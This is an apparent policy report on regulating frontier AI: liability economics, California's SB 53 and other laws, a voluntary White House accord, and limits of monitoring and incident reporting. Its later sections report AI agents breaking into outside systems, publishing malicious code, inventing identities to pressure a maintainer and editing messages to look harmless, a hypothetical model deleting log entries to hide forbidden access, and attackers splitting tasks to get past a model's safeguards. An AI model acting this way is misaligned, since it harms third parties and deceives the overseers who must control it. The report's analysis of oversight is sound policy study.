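The basic economic argument for prior restriction is that a harm large enough to justify stopping a release may well be too large for the developer to pay for, so liability is least likely to prevent it. Suppose that delaying a release would cost the developer $300 million and reduce the chance of a $50 billion harm by one percentage point. The delay would be worth $500 million to society. But a developer worth $20 billion would save only $200 million in expected damages by waiting, even if it were certain to be held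 liable, so it would release the model.

The argument depends on the delay removing the risk. If attackers can use a competitor's model, or if the same danger returns when the delay ends, the benefit shrinks. A delay that removed half of the remaining risk would be justified only if the potential harm exceeded $60 billion.

### Why economists often favour using both

Liability and regulation fail for different reasons, so one can sometimes make up for the other's weaknesses. Shavell models an industry in which each company knows how much harm it could do, somewhere between $10,000 and $100,000, but the regulator knows only the range. The regulator therefore has to set the same standard for everyone. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for companies that could do less than $55,000 of harm and too little for those that could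 do more.

He then adds liability and varies how well it works:

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better tool if used alone | Best required spending if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top row, the required minimum of $70 affects only companies that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. The rest spend more than that because they fear a lawsuit. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard, which spares low-risk companies some unnecessary expense, and rely on liability to make the dangerous ones spend more. In the bottom row, liability adds nothing because it is too weak to make any company spend more than the standard requires.

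How well liability deters a frontier developer could depend on the danger. For ordinary accidents, the developer seems to have enough money to pay damages and a good chance of having to pay them. For a catastrophe, it looks more like a company that liability would not deter, so prevention would depend entirely on the safety rule.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that companies go bankrupt or escape lawsuits. In their model, companies face a negligence rule but do not know exactly how much care a court will demand. Extra care then reduces both the chance of an accident and the chance that a court finds the company negligent if one happens.

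If companies are only slightly unsure how much care a court will require, a little more care takes them safely past the standard, so they spend too much on precautions. If they are very unsure, a little more care barely changes their odds in court, and they have a fair chance of avoiding liability however little they do, so they spend too little. A new technology such as genetic engineering creates great uncertainty because early courts would struggle to say what proper testing looked like. Frontier AI seems to be in much the same position.

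A minimum safety rule corrects the tendency to spend too little on safety, but it makes things worse where companies were already spending too much. Kolstad and colleagues also show that the minimum should normally be below the ideal level of care, because the rule is only a floor and liability will lead companies to take the remaining care.

Many industries already combine prior restrictions with liability. American drug companies must test a medicine before they can sell it, and they can still face lawsuits afterwards. For frontier AI, van der Merwe and colleagues also favour a combination, but say they would probably pick regulation if they had to choose one. Weil would rely mainly on liability. They disagree partly because Weil doubts that regulators can identify the right precautions in advance, while van der Merwe and colleagues worry more about harms that courts cannot trace or companies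 cannot pay for.

The case for using liability and prior restrictions together supports some restrictions better than others. In both economic models, regulation means a required level of care, and any company that meets it may carry on. A licence that depends on passing safety tests fits that description, but a rule that bars foreigners from using a model does not, because it applies however careful the developer is. Defending such a rule requires showing that the use it bars does more harm than good even with proper safeguards.

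### Where the model breaks down

All of these calculations depend on a probability, and for the worst dangers nobody has a reliable one. In the invented example, a 1% risk justified the delay only if the harm exceeded $30 billion. At a 5% risk the threshold falls to $6 billion, and at 0.1% it rises to $300 billion. Informed people could easily disagree by that much about the risk from a new model, and the formula does not show who is right.

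Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, notes that liability does not require officials to work out expected harm, as a tax on risky activity would, because injurers pay for the harm that occurs. But the developer still has to estimate the risk when it decides how careful to be, and if it is too optimistic, the threat of a lawsuit will not make it careful enough. In an extension of his model of liability and regulation used together, Shavell assumes the regulator knows something about the danger that companies do not. When the danger is greater than companies think, the best regulatory minimum in his example rises from $70 to $81. When it is smaller than they think, the best minimum is zero, because companies are already cautious enough. Adjusting the minimum this way helps only if the regulator does know more than companies.

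Irreversible harm weakens the case for liability. Expected-loss calculations treat a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million. That is reasonable for losses a society can recover from, but much less so for a disaster that permanently damages it, where most people would pay extra to avoid the risk. Each court case also helps to show what reasonable care requires, and companies adjust, but this comes too late if the first accident is a catastrophe. Kolstad and colleagues suggest that regulation alone may be appropriate when a harm is so new that its effects are unclear, people suspect it could be catastrophic, and a lawsuit has no chance of success.

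The point of making companies pay for harm is to make them careful, and that works even when money cannot compensate the victim, most obviously when the victim has died. Shavell argues that compensation cannot be the main justification for liability anyway, since ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply.

Damages are hard to set at the right amount. Courts tend to base damages for a death on the victim's lost future earnings, which produces low figures for children and the elderly. A company that expects to pay those figures will take too little care. Shavell proposes that the company pay the victim's financial losses as damages and the rest of the harm as a fine to the state. But fines, like damages, are limited by the company's assets, so a company that has lost everything to its victims cannot pay the fine.

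## What do monitoring and reporting laws require of developers?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws to narrow the knowledge gap between frontier developers and regulators. The laws require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but let them release models without asking permission. The European Union requires more, while the White House has accepted voluntary promises.

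### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and at least $100 million to train, plus some expensive modified versions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one of the bill's most controversial provisions, a "kill switch" for shutting down a model and its copies. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, and companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

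Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after heavy industry opposition. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then commissioned the report in which Bommasani and colleagues proposed "trust but verify". The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed later state bills and found that they put more weight on transparency and less on liability. California's Senate Bill 53 was the first of these to become law. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

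### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a model, they must publish a short transparency report on its intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report certain incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

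The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles incidents. In its transparency reports, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, it must also send the state a summary of any assessments of the risk from internal deployment.

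These summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The office keeps them confidential. Developers can also black out parts of their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

The law leaves most of the content of a framework to the developer. For example, the developer must say what level of ability it would treat as dangerous, but the law does not set that level. The law also requires the developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the developer weakens the framework in any important way, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

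This gives lawyers a reason to advise against ambitious promises, because a company that promises less is less likely to break a promise. But anyone can compare the published frameworks, and a company whose safety plan is much thinner than its competitors' may have to explain itself to customers and journalists. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

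### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

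Frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

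The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

This short list leaves out some alarming events. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would apparently have no duty to report the theft under SB 53. The Hugging Face breach may not have qualified either. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its models had also deceived the company in the way the last definition describes.

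### Whistleblowers, penalties and lawsuits

California already protected employees who report suspected violations of the law. SB 53 extends this protection to reports of certain dangers that may not break any law, but only for employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of these employees reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish or silence them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

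The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that only just counts as large, this is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Penalties for several violations can add up, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine, but a rich company could treat a single penalty as a minor expense.

A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. People injured by a model have no equivalent right under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue for its civil penalties. They can still bring claims under other laws, and SB 53 may help them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs allege that the company violated California's computer fraud law, and cite SB 53 to argue that the model's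 autonomy is no defence.

### An imagined incident

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model to write some of its own software. On 1 March, engineers discover that the model has been deleting entries from its activity log to hide that it entered a part of the company's network it had been told to avoid. Nobody was testing it for this kind of behaviour.

The developer must first decide whether this is a critical safety incident. Nobody has been hurt, so it qualifies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company makes this judgement itself, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that the incident doesn't qualify, because then it need not file an incident report. A safety employee who disagreed could go to the Attorney General. Members of the public can also report incidents, though they would rarely know about one inside a company.

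If the developer concludes on 4 March that the incident qualifies, the deadline is unclear because the law does not define "discovering". It could be 16 March, counting from the day the engineers found the deletions, or 19 March, counting from the company's decision. In the report, the developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a short, plain statement and say whether it involved internal use. The developer does not have to hand over the logs or the model.

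The Office of Emergency Services must then review the report. The office or the Attorney General can send it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The public cannot obtain the report through a records request, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

SB 53 does not let the office inspect the model, order a repair or stop a release. The developer could put the model on sale on 20 March as long as it published its transparency report. The state would have more leverage if the developer had promised in its own framework to hold back any model caught deceiving its monitors. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty for breaking that promise, but the penalty would not prohibit the release.

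An incident report might still lead another authority to impose a hard access limit. If California sent the report to federal officials, they could use their own powers to restrict access, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The report could give them the factual basis that critics said the June decision lacked.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 are much like California's law. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has a category called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which normally covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against hackers. The Act gives little detail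 on how to do this, so a voluntary Code of Practice supplies it.

The table draws mainly on CSIS's comparison.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed or adopted | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | June 2024 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm |
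| Outside checks | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used them | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used them | Independent audit required | Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes | Yes, mostly through a separate EU directive |
| Scale of harm | About 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | About 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | About 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | Includes a single death, a serious cybersecurity breach or a violation of fundamental rights |

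Illinois differs from the other states mainly in requiring an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and New York's dropped theirs after fierce opposition. In the debate over Europe's Code of Practice, companies objected that outside evaluation went beyond what the AI Act required. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who led the work on that part of the code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final version lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the developer cannot find suitable experts.

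A company that operates in both New York and California, and has an incident that qualifies under both states' laws, will have to report it to New York within three days, even though California allows 15. The company may not understand what happened by then, so its first report may be wrong.

The EU's incident rules differ more in what they cover than in their reporting deadlines. Under the Code of Practice, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach if it involved a model on the European market, even if no one was injured.

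The EU also has stronger powers to respond. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. So the EU can use the same law to monitor a model and to impose a hard access limit on it, although developers do not need approval before releasing one.

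The state laws face federal opposition. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override them. CSIS argues that federal legislators should learn from the states' experiments instead of treating them as an obstacle.

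### The White House accord

The White House chose a voluntary approach in September 2026. On September 29, Trump signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The two-page document describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

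1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends) during training and deployment. This includes making sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure problems are fixed.

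The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

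On paper, the accord asks for an external auditor and an independent board committee, neither of which SB 53 requires. But the accord's reports go to the company's own directors, whereas SB 53 requires developers to give some information to the state and some to the public. Under the accord, a board that learned of a serious problem could keep it secret as long as the company fixed it.

A company that breaks the accord would probably face no legal consequences. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The administration could still pressure a company informally, and after June no developer would assume it could safely ignore that pressure.

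SB 53 might also give some of these promises legal force by accident. If a large developer writes the accord's audits into its published framework, the law requires the developer to carry them out. A company that falsely claimed that an independent auditor was checking its controls might violate the law's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. That would depend on what the company had published, and California's Attorney General would have to bring the case.

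Supporters see the accord as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said "this is a start", and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues instead for legal liability and regulation, because he says the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

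Events before the accord give some support to Pascal's view. On the day the companies signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. An internal team like the one the accord describes might have raised the same concerns, but the accord would have given it no power to make executives listen beyond a route to the board.

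### Computing power or company size?

All of these rules must define whom they cover. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) explains that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models and a narrow one misses dangerous ones.

The most common measure is the number of computing operations used in training. The think tank Third Way compares this to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. A developer can estimate the number before training begins, and regulators can use it to decide which companies to regulate without first agreeing on how to test for dangerous abilities.

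Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a model below the threshold today may be as dangerous as one that was above it last year. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, worried legislators for this reason. It reportedly cost only about $6 million, although the experiments leading up to it probably cost far more.

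The choice of threshold also greatly affects how many models a law covers. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations, and around 15 more between that and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. CSIS concludes that California's threshold would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. These counts are probably too low, because developers often keep their training figures secret and Epoch AI can list only the models for which it has an estimate. This secrecy is another weakness of the measure, because outsiders may not be able to tell which companies the law applies to.

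A second Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than individual models. American law often takes this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. A bank, for example, remains under supervision when it invents a new kind of loan. Regulating the company also makes sense for dangers that arise before a release, such as weak security or an internal model that evades monitoring.

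A revenue test might also miss a well-funded start-up that trains a very capable model before it has any product to sell. A test based on spending would work better in that case. A Michigan bill, which has not become law, would cover developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for their models over the previous 12 months, and would then apply to any of their models that cost more than $5 million. This would cover cheaper models from companies with big budgets, but regulators would have to work out which experiments to count.

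SB 53 defines frontier developers by computing power and places heavier duties on those with higher revenue. This spares small companies much of the paperwork, but Newsom's objection to SB 1047 still applies, since a small developer's dangerous model could fall outside the law altogether. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The EU addresses this problem more directly by letting its AI Office designate a model below the threshold if the office judges it dangerous enough. This is flexible, but it relies on officials noticing the model in time.

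### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), Carnegie's thirteen-author study of the law, came out in November 2026. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the California report that proposed the approach, so he is not an outside critic. Of the other authors, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

The study finds that several dangers that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented concerns, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. It argues that SB 53 helps by producing evidence for later laws, and that the law has already inspired those in New York and Illinois. The study calls SB 53 a critical first step and says further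 steps should follow.

They identify three areas that need more work, including California's system for evaluating models and checking developers' claims. SB 53 lets a company decide whether to use outside evaluators, so for now the state may have little to compare a developer's own assessment with.

The state also needs to get enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort through it. SB 53's narrow definitions make this harder, because the office may never learn of smaller incidents that could warn of a larger one. Outsiders have little information for judging the first year, since incident reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027.

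The third area is recursive self-improvement, which the study describes as AI fully automating AI research and development, potentially leading to an explosion in capability. This could happen inside a company long before it releases anything. The state's main source of information about such internal developments is the regular risk summaries that SB 53 requires, but under the standard schedule a summary could be three months old before the next one arrives. The law does not require a developer to slow down while officials read a summary.

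## Can monitoring and reporting detect danger early enough?

Monitoring prevents harm only if a computer records some sign of danger and someone notices it, works out what it means, and tells a person with the power to step in, who must then act before the harm occurs. Even if California's officials read every risk summary on the day it arrived, they could act only on what the developer had noticed and chosen to include.

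If each of these five steps works nine times out of ten, and failures at different steps are independent, the whole chain works only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

How quickly people have to act depends on the danger. Someone planning a shooting may leave signs for months, but an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) can do damage within an hour.

### The agent incidents of 2026

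OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the test.

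The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the internal alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July. OpenAI accepted responsibility two days later.

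OpenAI had one warning about six weeks before the main attack and another eleven days before it, but neither prevented the attack. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In fairness to the staff on call, the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack, so some suspicious activity was normal.

Hugging Face did better. It detected and stopped the intruder itself, although it could not tell which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that its security team had found the activity internally, but Reuters reported that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had contained and disclosed it. CTech says OpenAI called that account inaccurate without specifying the errors. The dates in OpenAI's later report fit both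 versions fairly well, since OpenAI did have an internal alert, but it came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in all. Machines that should have had no internet access were online because Anthropic and an outside testing company had misunderstood each other. The earliest incidents dated from April, so evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months when the review began on 23 July. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

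In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. OpenAI has since promised that its staff will get alerts about problems within 30 minutes, according to CyberScoop, but even that might be too slow for an incident like the second one.

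The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, detected its own incident sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent invented several online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless.

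On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and shut down every run within an hour. But the behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI admits it found out through general security monitoring because it had nothing designed to watch the agents as they worked. An agent that had not used Tor might have carried on for longer.

In all three cases, the testers had deliberately removed or weakened some of the models' usual safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. They are better evidence that the testers did not watch closely enough when they had highly skilled models practise hacking.

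### Rare events and false alarms

Watching everything more closely would produce mostly false alarms, even with an excellent detector, because dangerous events are so rare. Anthropic's six bad runs were about one in 23,500, although the tests were designed to make models hack.

In a hypothetical case, a developer handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

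| | Malicious conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | About 100,000 |
| Missed or correctly ignored | 1 | About 99.9 million |

Each alarm has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being real. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need about 2,100 eight-hour shifts to check them all.

A detector that caught all 100 malicious conversations would add only one true alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, reducing false alarms from 100,000 to about 10,000, but still only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

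Account history can help more. Suppose every user has ten conversations, and ten users are responsible for all 100 malicious ones. If reviewers look only at accounts with at least two flagged conversations, they will almost certainly see all ten malicious accounts, along with about 450 innocent ones. A small team could review these accounts, about one in 46 of which is a real threat.

Real results would be worse, because this calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random. A crime novelist or a security researcher might set off the detector every week. An attacker could also open a new account for each conversation. Identity checks make this harder by letting a developer link one person's accounts and keep banned users out. Human reviewers can consider context that software misses, but they are slow and may disagree.

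The number of false alarms a developer can tolerate also depends on how it responds to an alarm. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a plan for ChatGPT to be more careful with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. A false alarm would then give an innocent user a less detailed answer, but it could be far more serious if the developer calls the police.

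### Detection without a report: Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a young person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it, and the company banned the account, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people, including five children at a school, and then herself.

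OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to law enforcement if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. 1News (2026) reports that the company had found no credible or imminent planning.

OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, considered a referral and decided against it. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Israel National News, that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that some employees urged the company to alert the authorities. Outsiders cannot easily judge how clear the warning was. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the company would not give the conversations to the province, which has sued OpenAI in California.

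The word "imminent" seems to have been a large part of the problem. People can rarely tell from a chat log when someone will act, and this user acted eight months later. But an account's significance is much easier to see after a massacre. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, and it is unclear whether a police visit in June would have prevented a shooting the following February.

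The ban didn't work either. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, notes that the user kept using ChatGPT through other accounts.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, according to DW. The company has also changed its approach, and *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* quotes it as saying that it would now report the original account. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but, as Bot Mutiny points out, gave no breakdown of that figure. Nobody can say whether the new approach works better without knowing how many of the people referred were real threats, or how many threats OpenAI missed.

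### The privacy objection

Reporting more people to the police means reporting more who would never have hurt anyone. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes how hard it is to balance public safety against freedom from surveillance by companies and governments.

Some suicidal people might stop asking chatbots for help if they thought an employee was reading their conversations. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With around 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, that is well over a million people a week.

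The methods that reduce false alarms also tend to be the most intrusive. To use account history, a developer has to keep old conversations, which hackers could steal or a government could demand. Identity checks link those conversations to a name and exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. A government could also require a developer to search for political dissidents with a system built to find violent users.

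Supporters of monitoring can reply that software does most of the reading. In the invented case, reviewers would see only about one conversation in 1,000. This helps, but at the scale of ChatGPT, reviewers could still see many people's conversations.

Hard access limits intrude on privacy too. Vetted access makes all users prove who they are before they have done anything suspicious. A developer that relies on monitoring can reserve identity checks for people who want help with the riskiest tasks. So privacy is a good reason to limit the data developers collect and how long they keep it, but a weaker reason to prefer access limits over monitoring.

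Some of this worry would ease if an independent body could check how developers use what they collect. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation connected with the shooting. The company has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

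### Do people report what they find?

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It is hard to say how many crashes the system has prevented, because regulators also responded to the TWA crash by requiring alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and flying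 became safer for many other reasons.

OpenAI's discovery in late May was a bit like United's near miss. If OpenAI had told other developers at the time, Anthropic might have searched its records two months earlier. But a warning does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. AISI's agents began misbehaving four days after OpenAI publicly explained what happened at Hugging Face.

Drug safety reporting is a less encouraging example. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that the median estimate of side effects missing from official reporting systems was 94%. Even in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%. Drug regulators can still learn from the few reports they get, because an unusual reaction that keeps appearing with one drug stands out. But it takes many patients for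 such a pattern to appear, and society cannot wait for one if the first case could be a catastrophe.

Frontier developers might report more reliably than doctors, because there are only a few of them and the law can require them to report. But they have much more to lose from a damaging report.

The best evidence that disclosure reduces harm comes from laws that make companies tell people when their data has been stolen. American states adopted these laws at different times, which allowed *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) to compare states with and without them. Using identity thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, the paper found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6% on average, a useful but small effect. Nobody could do a similar study of AI catastrophes because,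 unlike identity theft, they are not common enough to measure.

Developers also publish reports about misuse of their models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that they worked for a security company. Anthropic's report on the campaign, *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Over about ten days the company worked out the scale of the operation, closed accounts and warned victims. Monitoring ended the campaign, but only after a few of the attacks had succeeded.

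OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. Reports like this show that developers catch some serious attackers, but we cannot work out what share they catch from these reports or from Anthropic's September 2026 report. A developer could roughly estimate this share by hiring people to pose as attackers and counting how many its reviewers find.

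### Why raw incident counts mislead

Critics of incident reporting object that a rising incident count may not mean AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count combines how often people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often that use causes harm.

They illustrate this with American users who seek support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. In an OECD database of news reports, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories about the problem, they were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

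They then estimated that the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. But the number of conversations in which people sought this kind of support tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the proportion that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%.

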